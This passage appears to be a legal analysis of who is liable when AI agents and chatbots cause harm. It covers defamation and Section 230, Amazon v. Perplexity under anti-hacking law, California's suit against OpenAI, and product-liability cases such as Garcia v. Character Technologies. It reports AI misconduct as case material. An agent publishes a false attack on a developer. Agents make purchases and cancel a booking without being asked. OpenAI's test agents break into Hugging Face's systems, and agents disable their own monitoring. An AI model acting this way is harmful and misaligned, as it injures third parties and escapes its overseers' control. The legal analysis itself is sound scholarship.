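Cost is another barrier. American claimants normally pay their own lawyers even if they win. Many states also have statutes that let defendants end weak lawsuits over public speech early, and these often make the losing claimant pay the defendant's legal fees. Tennessee's highest court used one to order the dismissal of a property developer's claim against a resident who had written a negative Google review, according to Tennessee Courts' *Tennessee Supreme Court Dismisses Developer’s Defamation Lawsuit Against Resident*. Shambaugh could spend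 a lot of money identifying someone who cannot pay damages. He could instead sue a defendant whose name is known, such as OpenClaw's author, a model maker or GitHub, but American law may protect them, as the next section explains.

Defamation claims also have short time limits, one year in the UK and two in Florida, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025). Where a one-year limit applies, a claim over the original post will expire in February 2027.

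Shambaugh has not publicly called for damages. He asked the user to shut the agent down, and declined to publish clues about the user's identity to avoid a witch hunt. He wants users to be liable for their agents, agents to be traceable to their owners, and platforms to be required to enforce these rules. Traceability would have helped him most, because even strict liability under Canadian law is of little use when nobody can identify the defendant.

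## Lawsuits over false AI statements and the reach of Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the main reason Shambaugh would struggle to sue GitHub over the attack on him. It is less clear whether the statute also protects the agent's user or the companies behind the agent. No court appears to have applied it to a post that an AI agent wrote and published, so the best guides are lawsuits over chatbots, search summaries and advertisements.

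### What the statute protects

Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". An interactive computer service is, roughly, any website, app or other system that gives many people access to a server. If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author of the post but not Meta.

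Section 230 does not cover content that the defendant helped to make. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information, so one post can have several content providers.

Courts decide whether a defendant helped develop content by asking whether it contributed to what makes the content unlawful. This material-contribution test keeps "development" from covering edits such as spelling corrections, which a literal reading might include. The leading case, from 2008, concerned Roommates.com, a website that required people looking for a flatmate to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 did not protect the site for these questions, because it had demanded the allegedly discriminatory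 information. The court held that Section 230 did protect the site for what users wrote in an open comment box.

### Whether a model's output is the company's own

Most scholars who have written about the question think Section 230 does not protect a model's own output. Volokh takes this view in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the statute, agrees. If a chatbot invents a criminal conviction, no other person supplied that information. The invention also makes the statement defamatory, so the model's contribution is material.

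The best counterargument is that a generative model is a neutral tool. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, point out that its output depends on what the user types, and that it works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. This is fairly persuasive when the user supplies the lie, for example by asking for a post claiming that a neighbour has been to prison, or when the model accurately repeats a false newspaper report. It is much weaker when someone asks a neutral question and the model makes up the answer.

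In March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, rejected the neutral-tool argument in *Bouck v. Meta*. Scammers had used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to lure people into buying Chinese penny stocks, and the buyers alleged that Meta's advertising software had turned the scammers' prompts into new text and images. Seeborg accepted that the software would not have produced this language without the scammers, but called it "still the creation of Meta", according to Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). On the same day he dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements.

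The *Bouck* plaintiffs got past Section 230 but still lost. Seeborg dismissed their case in June because, if Meta had made the false statements itself, the claim was really a securities fraud claim, which a federal statute barred them from bringing under state law.

### The Walters ruling and disclaimers

AI companies have so far relied mainly on ordinary defamation law to defend against defamation suits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted nine suits over AI output in American courts by June 2026.

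OpenAI won one of the earliest lawsuits over false AI statements. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise another lawsuit, brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that the foundation's lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. The journalist discovered within an hour and a half that this was untrue, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025).

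Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds. First, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* explains that the journalist had seen repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce what he called "flat-out fictional responses". Cason also found neither negligence nor actual malice, the ABA Journal reports, and held that Walters could not recover damages.

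None of these grounds involved Section 230. The law firm Haynes Boone also does not list it among the arguments in OpenAI's earlier motion to dismiss, which the court had denied without explanation.

The disclaimer argument would help much less with an agent's post. The journalist had read the warnings himself, but readers of a blog post have not seen the model maker's warning to its customer about errors. A prominent label saying that an AI wrote the post and nobody checked it might have a similar effect. However, some commenters sided with the agent against Shambaugh even though it openly presented itself as an AI.

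Courts may also treat search summaries differently from chatbot conversations. In May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results (PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*). The judges found that nothing had warned readers that the text might be unreliable, according to Connor, who covered the ruling for the broadcaster DW. Google said it would appeal. In January 2026 Google relied on disclaimers in an Illinois case, Mealey's' *Google* (2026) reports. The plaintiff says an overview described him as serving a life sentence for multiple murders. No ruling on the disclaimer argument appears to have been published.

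### A solar company that lost customers

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a stronger claim than Walters because it can identify people who believed the statement. It alleges that Google's AI Overviews included a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive sales practices. According to the complaint, none of the sources cited in the overview contained the accusation. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even after the chief executive explained that the story was false. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

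The company sued in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. Google moved the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back because Google had missed the deadline (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026)). Neither court appears to have ruled yet on fault, disclaimers or Section 230.

Volokh thinks Wolf River is probably not a public figure, in which case it would generally have to prove only negligence. Wolf River could argue that a careful company would check whether the pages its software cites support the software's statements. Google might answer that no such check is perfect. A disclaimer would be a weak defence when customers have actually cancelled.

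### Robby Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely stated that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Starbuck and Meta settled that August, and he became an adviser to the company on bias in AI. No court ruled on disclaimers, fault or Section 230 in the case.

Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements. According to the complaint, Google's chatbots falsely said, among other things, that he was a convicted criminal and that several women had accused him of sexual assault. In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss, which argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) does not mention Section 230, and Google assumed for its motion that an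 AI's output can be defamatory.

The decision is preliminary. At this stage, Delaware courts accept the claimant's allegations and ask only whether the claim could succeed. Some of Starbuck's allegations come from the chatbot's output, including that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 people and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. Adams would not reject these before the parties had exchanged evidence. But a model's output about its own design and user records is just as likely to be invented as its output about Starbuck's life, so he will need better evidence at trial.

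His warnings to Google are more promising. Both sides accepted for now that he is a public figure, so he must prove actual malice by the people at Google responsible for the statements. He alleges that Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. If the letters identified the same falsehoods and the responsible staff did nothing, he may be able to meet that standard. Adams also declined to consider Google's disclaimers because she had no evidence of what they contained or who had seen them.

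Volokh has long argued that an AI company should be liable if it learns that its software keeps making a specific false claim and fails to take reasonable steps to stop it, as he notes in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*. This rule works for a chatbot that gives thousands of people the same wrong answer, but less well for an agent that publishes one attack. By the time the victim complains to the model maker, the post is already on a website that the model maker may not control.

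### The website that hosted the post

When an agent publishes a false statement, Section 230 is easiest to apply to the website. GitHub hosted text that someone else had created, so it should be protected whether that someone was the user, the model maker or both. Unlike the tavern owner who left an insult on the wall, GitHub would probably be protected even if Shambaugh had complained and it had ignored him. In a 1997 case, anonymous messages on America Online had falsely advertised T-shirts mocking the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing and given a man's phone number. He received a stream of abusive calls and told the company, but a federal appeals court held that he could not sue it for failing to remove the messages promptly.

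Using AI to moderate posts does not remove Section 230 protection. The law firm Crowell & Moring cites a 2024 ruling to that effect from a case against the social network X.

In August 2026, in a case against Meta, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. A company that asks a trial judge to dismiss a case under Section 230 and loses must therefore usually wait until the end of the case to appeal. The technology blog Techdirt objects that the statute's real value was in ending bad lawsuits early. Trial judges can still dismiss such suits early, but a mistaken refusal could now cost a small website years of legal fees.

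### The developer and the model maker

A developer's position depends on how much it contributed to the words. Meta makes both Muse and the model behind it, so if Muse invented an accusation in an email, Meta could hardly claim another company had created it. OpenClaw's author has a better argument because he supplied only the harness, and he can say the accusation came from a company's model or from the user. But he would first have to show that software running on users' own computers counts as an interactive computer service. Some courts have accepted this for downloadable programs, including antivirus software that fetches updates from a server.

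His position would be weaker if OpenClaw's own standing instructions had encouraged the agent to attack people. Unlike an instruction to write clearly, an instruction to expose critics' hidden motives might contribute to a libel.

The model maker has the weakest claim to protection, because its model composed the sentences. It might argue that the user's combative personality file produced them. That argument would be difficult after *Bouck*, at least in Judge Seeborg's court, because the scammers in that case contributed more to the fraudulent advertisements than the user admits contributing to the post about Shambaugh. But the model maker may not need Section 230. Unless someone had warned the company about this agent, Shambaugh would find it hard to show that anyone there knew of the false statement. He would also have to prove which company's model wrote it.

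### The user who blames the model

Section 230 protects users as well as providers. In 2006 California's highest court applied it to a woman who had reposted someone else's allegedly defamatory article in online discussion groups. She was not liable because she had only passed the article on, though its author still could be.

The user of the agent that attacked Shambaugh could try the same argument, claiming that the model maker was the "other" content provider and that the user merely ran the account where the words appeared. A model cannot be a content provider, because the statute requires a "person or entity", but the company that made it can be. The user could also argue that asking an agent to blog often about code contributes nothing to a libel.

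But the comparison with the woman in California is weak. She found an article that already existed, while the agent's post existed only because the user had set up a system to write and publish posts. The user may also have written the personality file that told the agent not to stand down. A court could easily decide that this made the user partly responsible for developing the post.

Still, the material-contribution test may help the user, because it applies to the unlawful part of the content and not to the post as a whole. A user who gives an agent vague, harmless instructions contributes less to any particular lie than one who supervises its drafts closely. Section 230 might then protect inattentive users more than careful ones, much as the actual malice rule does. The user and the model maker might each claim that the other was the real author. The words "in whole or in part" should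 prevent both from being immune, since a court can find that each helped to create the post.

### Purchases, bookings and other acts

Section 230 has little bearing on most of what consumer agents do. It prevents courts from treating a defendant as the publisher or speaker of someone else's information. The user whose agent bought a $900 chair and the gym member whose place an agent cancelled are not complaining about anything published. Both agents sent text to a server, but the harm came from the purchase and the cancellation that the server then processed.

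The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in 2019. Santa Monica had banned home-rental websites from processing bookings for unregistered properties, and Airbnb and HomeAway argued that Section 230 protected them because property owners had written the listings. The court disagreed because the city had only required the companies to stop taking those bookings, not to check or remove any listing.

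Some transactions involve both speech and acts. Suppose an agent buys a phone that the seller has falsely listed as new. If the user sues the developer for repeating the seller's description, the developer can argue that the false information came from someone else. Section 230 would not help the developer if the complaint is that the agent bought the phone without asking. If the agent itself made up the claim that the phone was new, the developer is in the same position as a company whose chatbot invented something.

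### Defamation as a design defect

Defamation liability usually depends on what someone knew about a particular statement, but often nobody at an AI company has read the statement before its victim does. Volokh has argued that a private figure who proves actual losses should instead be able to recover by showing that the company designed its system carelessly. Wolf River, for instance, could show that Google displayed accusations without checking them against the cited pages, and that a check would have been affordable. For an agent, the comparable precaution would be a confirmation step before it posts factual claims about a named person.

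Section 230 is also less likely to bar a design claim. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) explains that the judge in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California case about harm to young users of social media, distinguished a platform's decisions about publishing other people's content from its decisions about designing its own features. Section 230 protected only the publishing decisions. But a claimant cannot avoid the statute just by calling a publishing decision a design decision, and damage to reputation always depends on someone reading the words.

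Safer designs can also suppress accurate information. In 2024 people found that ChatGPT stopped responding when it had to name Jonathan Turley, a law professor about whom it had earlier invented a harassment allegation. Blocking his name kept ChatGPT from repeating the allegation, but also from discussing his work or anyone else with the same name.

### The First Amendment reply

AI companies can reply that the First Amendment protects a model's output as speech. Hilbert summarises the argument that listeners have a right to receive information and that companies exercise editorial discretion when they decide how a model should respond. The companies can also cite a 1991 case about two people who relied on a mushroom guide, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply product liability to the book's ideas, partly because it feared that doing so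 would inhibit authors and publishers.

One objection to treating a chatbot's output as protected speech is that nobody at the company knows what the model will say. Hilbert cites Austin and Levy, who argue that protected speech requires "speech certainty", meaning that speakers know what they said when they said it. At an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

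Even if the output is speech, the First Amendment does not fully protect its publisher. The Supreme Court held in 1974 that states may let private individuals recover for defamation if they prove fault, but may not impose liability without fault. That decision concerned the news media, but its reasoning would allow a company like Wolf River to sue for negligent design. It would also cast doubt on strict product liability for the same false sentence. Public figures would face a further obstacle, because in 1988 the Court required Jerry Falwell, a famous preacher, to prove actual malice even though he was suing a magazine for emotional distress, not defamation. Starbuck probably could not avoid that requirement by calling Google's chatbot defective.

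Companies that claim a model's output as their own expression under the First Amendment will find it hard to argue under Section 230 that someone else provided it. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia used similar reasoning against TikTok in 2024, holding that its algorithm's recommendations were TikTok's own expression and so Section 230 did not protect them.

### Bills to change Section 230

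In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to make clear that AI companies have no Section 230 immunity for content their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Fortune (2025) quotes Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, as saying that Hawley expected courts to extend Section 230 as far as they could. *Bouck* suggests that this fear was exaggerated for text a model writes, but it is one trial judge's ruling and does not bind other courts.

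Hawley has since called for full repeal. In December 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill becomes law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, they will have to reintroduce it.

Repealing Section 230 would help Shambaugh more than Hawley's narrower 2023 bill would have. Repeal would let him argue that GitHub was responsible for leaving the post online after a complaint, so he could sue a company that has money and is easy to find. Hawley's bill would have kept GitHub's protection and addressed the company whose model wrote the attack, which Shambaugh has not been able to identify. But after repeal, websites facing such claims would have good reason to delete anything a reader complains about, including accurate criticism.

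## Amazon v. Perplexity and who is acting when an agent enters a website

When an agent logs in to a shop with its user's password, either the user or the developer could count as the person who entered the site. The answer affects whom the shop can sue under anti-hacking law. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity, the developer of an agent that had been shopping on Amazon. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on how the main American anti-hacking statute applies to AI agents.

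### Amazon's objection to Comet

Perplexity, an AI startup, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Judge Milan Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that the browser runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does, and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. If the user wants something from Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

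Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that the company's AI products could not use its store, and objected again afterwards. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the visiting software to a website. Perplexity chose not to send a string that identified the Assistant. Amazon could have used such a string to block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon blocked the Assistant.

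Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon also had commercial reasons to object. It launched its own AI agents that year, and Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* points out that Amazon's store is designed to make people buy more than they came for, which doesn't work on an agent buying from a list.

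### The injunction of March 2026

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is mainly a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation it had, and obtained information by doing so. Amazon also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. A similar California statute applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes access to it.

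On March 9, 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal trial judge in California, ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' password-protected accounts until the case ended. She had earlier indicated that the decision was a close call. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she considered the access unauthorised because Amazon had not agreed to it, whether or not the customers had.

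The Ninth Circuit had reached a similar result in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that displayed people's contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' consent, it sent promotional messages through Facebook and continued after Facebook demanded that it stop. The court held Power Ventures liable. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the rule is that a platform can withdraw a company's access even if users voluntarily gave that company their passwords.

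Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit suspended Chesney's order on March 16, the day before it was due to take effect.

### The appeal court's reasoning

On August 4, a three-judge panel unanimously lifted the injunction. The judges concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so they did not decide whether Amazon could withdraw permission.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The user's browser fetched each page, and Perplexity received only screenshots from the user's computer. The panel took much of this description from a brief by the digital-rights organisation EFF and other groups. The Assistant also could not have gained access in the legal sense, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, and the panel considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

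Amazon argued that Perplexity had still entered its website, using the Assistant as a tool, because Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant at every stage. Perplexity replied that the Assistant was like Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details without anyone thinking that Apple has entered the store's website. The panel decided that the user had entered Amazon's website with the Assistant's help, and that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entry by Perplexity. The panel distinguished the Power Ventures case partly because the court there had assumed access without discussing it.

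The panel gave few reasons for this crucial step, and the location of the computers can't fully justify it. A criminal who hacks a bank through a stranger's laptop has surely accessed the bank's computers, even if the criminal's own machine never contacts them. Comet's users, unlike the laptop's owner, ask for the help. That is a good reason to treat an ordinary purchase as the user's act, but a much weaker one when the agent does something the user never asked for, which the panel did not have to consider.

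The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. Because the CFAA means the same thing in civil and criminal cases, a ruling for Amazon could have exposed shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity access Amazon's website.

The panel is less convincing on the California statute. That statute also covers people who cause access, and Perplexity's instructions seem to cause the Assistant's next click. The panel replied only that the user was still the person accessing the site. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the decision but notes that the court used largely the same reasoning for both statutes even though California's is broader.

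On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Amazon argued the ruling had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the Assistant and left the August decision in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). In that decision, the panel sent the lawsuit back to the trial court rather than ending it.

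### How far the ruling reaches

The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under two statutes on the evidence so far. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in telling retailers and publishers that they now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". Wilson Sonsini lists other claims that remain open, including trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's property, such as a server. A website might also use the federal ban on getting around technical locks that protect copyrighted material.

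The panel left open whether a developer might control an agent so closely that the developer itself gains entry, so the decision also does not establish that every agent acts only for its user. Dots and Muse are likely to test this question. They lack the fact that helped Perplexity most, because they run in the cloud and a machine the developer provides contacts the shop directly.

OpenAI or Meta could reply that the user is merely borrowing a computer. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman recalls a case in which a cable company stored television recordings for its customers. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. But he also recalls that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG, which supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and, as he understands the facts, helped them run it. Goldman thinks a provider may become responsible once it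 crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line".

Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit. This may reduce a developer's legal risk, but it does not make an agent less likely to buy the wrong thing or cancel a stranger's booking. A test based on control could even discourage safety measures. A shop would cite supervision such as Meta's Sentinel, which can block Muse's actions, as evidence that Meta controls the agent. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that supported Amazon, complained that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for its actions (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026)).

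### Negligence, contract and product claims

The panel expressly declined to decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant in tort. Negligence does not depend on who performed the final act. A car's manufacturer may be liable if the brakes fail, even though the motorist was driving. Similarly, if an agent sends a user's address to a fraudulent shop, the user could accept that she was the one who visited the site and still argue that the developer left out an obvious check.

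In a contract dispute, this reasoning would help the seller. If the user accessed Amazon and placed an order with a tool, Amazon can argue that the user made the purchase, much as the instrument view would have bound Heyneman in Davos. But accessing a website is not the same as agreeing to buy something, and the panel did not consider what the Assistant had authority to order.

Calling an agent a "tool" might slightly help someone who claims that it is a defective product. Perplexity's argument to the court that the Assistant has no intent beyond what the user directs could help them more. If an agent then does something that no user directed, its design is the obvious place to look for an explanation.

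### The user as the one who entered

Techdirt observes that the ruling shifts liability rather than removing it. In a footnote, the panel said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. If those terms ban outside agents, a customer who uses one breaks a contract.

Amazon would gain little by suing over one order of toothpaste, but it could close the customer's account. The customer might then lose a gift-card balance or a collection of e-books, which could be worth far more than any damages a court would award.

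A hacking claim against a customer would be harder to make. The customer uses their own account and password, and the Ninth Circuit said in 2016 that breaking a website's terms is not enough by itself to violate the CFAA. Amazon would have a better argument if it had first written to the customer withdrawing permission. It would still have to show $5,000 in losses, and one household's shopping is unlikely to cause that much. But Techdirt warns that a threatening letter can work without a lawsuit, and points out that the record industry spent years suing its own customers. Perhaps only fear of a public backlash would stop Amazon from suing its customers too.

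The user can also do little to prevent the problem. Perplexity decided what Comet would disclose about the Assistant, and most users have never heard of a user-agent string. Goldman worries that people could incur serious liability by accident if they had to check whether every website permitted their software. But he also acknowledges that Amazon had made its wishes clear and that website owners need some power to keep out hostile visitors.

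Sometimes nobody will be liable for hacking, because the user did not intend what the agent did. In the Melbourne case, an American court that followed the panel would probably treat Andrew Bird as the person who entered the gym's booking system, because he ran OpenClaw himself. But the CFAA requires intentional access, and he had not asked for the cancellation. Australia's federal Criminal Code punishes unauthorised changes to restricted data only if the person intends the change and knows it is unauthorised. A user who learned of such a cancellation and told the agent to repeat it would have a much weaker defence.

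### California's case against OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 during OpenAI's own tests. No consumer had given them a task, so OpenAI could not blame a user. The break-in allegedly involved 700 agents and 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court on November 16. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses the company of deceiving the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as a usable road or a clean river. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any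 profits from those practices. The state also seeks civil penalties, according to PYMNTS.

Under these theories, California does not have to show that OpenAI "accessed" a computer, so the question that decided Amazon's appeal does not arise. A CFAA claim would be difficult because, as Techdirt notes, no human decided to break in. By contrast, Robert Morris, the first well-known CFAA defendant, wrote and released his 1988 worm himself, although it spread much further than he had planned. Techdirt nevertheless thinks that AI companies could face CFAA claims over how they set up their tests.

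The deception claim looks like the safer of California's two theories, because the state can compare OpenAI's promises with its own reports. Boone writes that the complaint cites an October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. The nuisance claim is more ambitious, since only a few companies' systems were affected and a judge may doubt that the public was injured. Bonta responds that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure at risk. Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing its dangers. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply the doctrine to a company's marketing of opioid painkillers.

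OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI.

The remedies in California's suit would not compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim. But the case could help people harmed by consumer agents. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If the lawsuit produces internal documents that support his claim, someone injured by a dot could use them to show that OpenAI knew its models might exceed their instructions. OpenAI would answer that a consumer product has safeguards that a test may deliberately leave out.

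### Workday as its customers' agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California took a different approach to software that acts for someone else. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination.

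In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed much of Mobley's case against Workday to continue. American discrimination statutes cover an employer's legal agents as well as the employer. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday their traditional task of deciding which applicants to reject. Lin held that this could make Workday their legal agent, even if it performed the task with software instead of human recruiters. In May 2025 she let Mobley pursue his age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Lin did not find in either decision that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

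Lin considered what work the customers had delegated, while the Ninth Circuit focused on who had entered Amazon's computers. An advantage of her approach is that the vendor does not escape liability merely because it was serving a customer, and the customer may be liable too. Her approach also treats a company, not the software, as the legal agent, which would answer some of Desai and Riedl's objections.

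The approach would be hard to extend to Comet or Dots. Lin was interpreting statutes that mention agents, and the CFAA has no similar wording. A user arguing that the developer is their legal agent would have to rely on general agency law, which requires the developer to have agreed to act on the user's behalf and under the user's control. Perplexity would say that it agreed only to supply software. Treating the developer as a legal agent could also bind the user to deals they regret.

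## Garcia v. Character Technologies and whether AI software is a product

A user can sue a developer by claiming that its AI agent was a defective product, without having to prove that the developer was her legal agent. In most American states, a company that sells a defective product is strictly liable for the injuries the product causes, but that rule helps her only if software counts as a product. The best-known AI ruling on that point concerns a chatbot that talked to a teenager but took no actions for him.

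### The boy and the app

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, in April 2023. He mostly chose characters based on *Game of Thrones*. According to the allegations set out in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), he became addicted within a few months, withdrew from his family and quit his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. His parents confiscated his phone, but he found it five days later, exchanged messages with his favourite character and died by suicide shortly afterwards. ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit* dates his death to February 2024.

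His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. The defendants included Character Technologies (the app's developer), its two founders and Google. They asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. Like the ruling in Starbuck's suit against Google, her May 2025 decision was preliminary and took the claimant's allegations as true.

### Design choices and ideas

Florida follows a section of the Restatement (Second) of Torts that imposes strict liability for defective products but does not define "product". The section's examples include a car, a water heater and a chair. The newer Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". It also counts other things, such as electricity, as products if their distribution and use are similar enough.

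Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Courts had generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. One mother sued over a video game that she said had inspired a player to stab her son, and she lost because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas. Judges had disagreed about social media. A California court had compared Facebook to a service, while a federal judge had found that some functions of social media apps were similar enough to physical goods to count as products.

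Conway relied partly on a 2022 Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit someone. The injured person claimed that the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not any idea it expressed.

Conway divided Garcia's complaint in the same way. Some of it concerned what the characters said, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. The rest concerned the app's design: it did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and its characters imitated human habits such as stammering. Conway held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Hilbert describes the decision as treating an entire chatbot as a product, which goes further than Conway did.

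Her distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot. A character's stammer is a design choice but also part of what the character says. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but almost any harmful sentence from a chatbot depends on some design choice. Hilbert acknowledges that in such cases "the speech is the harm" and that the law has no clear way to separate the speech from the product.

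The distinction suits most agents better. When Operator bought eggs for Fowler, the problem was that the software paid without his approval, which has little to do with ideas. The blog post about Shambaugh is different because he objects to what the agent wrote.

Some agents may also fall outside product liability because the rules apply to businesses that distribute products commercially. The rules may not cover the author of OpenClaw, for example, who gave it away. This argument would be harder for Meta to make about Muse's free tier, which it offers as part of its business.

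### Google as a supplier

Google had not released the app, so Garcia sued Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component supplier is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

The founders had worked on LaMDA, an earlier Google model. Conway held that Google would not be liable merely because the founders later used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and had supplied computing power without which the app could not exist. Conway found these allegations sufficient, and contrasted them with a case in which designing car seats with the carmaker Saturn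 was not enough to make a company responsible for integrating the seats.

She also allowed a claim that Google aided and abetted the wrong. That claim requires actual knowledge, and Garcia alleged that Google's employees had researched the dangers of its models. A Google spokesperson told Law360 that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

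Claimants need this reasoning only when the developer and the model maker are different companies. In the Melbourne case, Anthropic supplied a finished model that ran inside OpenClaw, which was someone else's software. Nothing suggests that Anthropic helped to integrate the model, so the gym member would probably have to show that the model itself was defective. Anthropic's warning that the model could be "overly agentic" would be useful evidence. A company that only rents out standard servers should have a stronger defence. The least convincing part of Conway's ruling is the weight she gave to Google's computing power, because supplying chips is very different from deciding how a chatbot talks to children.

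### The settlement and later suits

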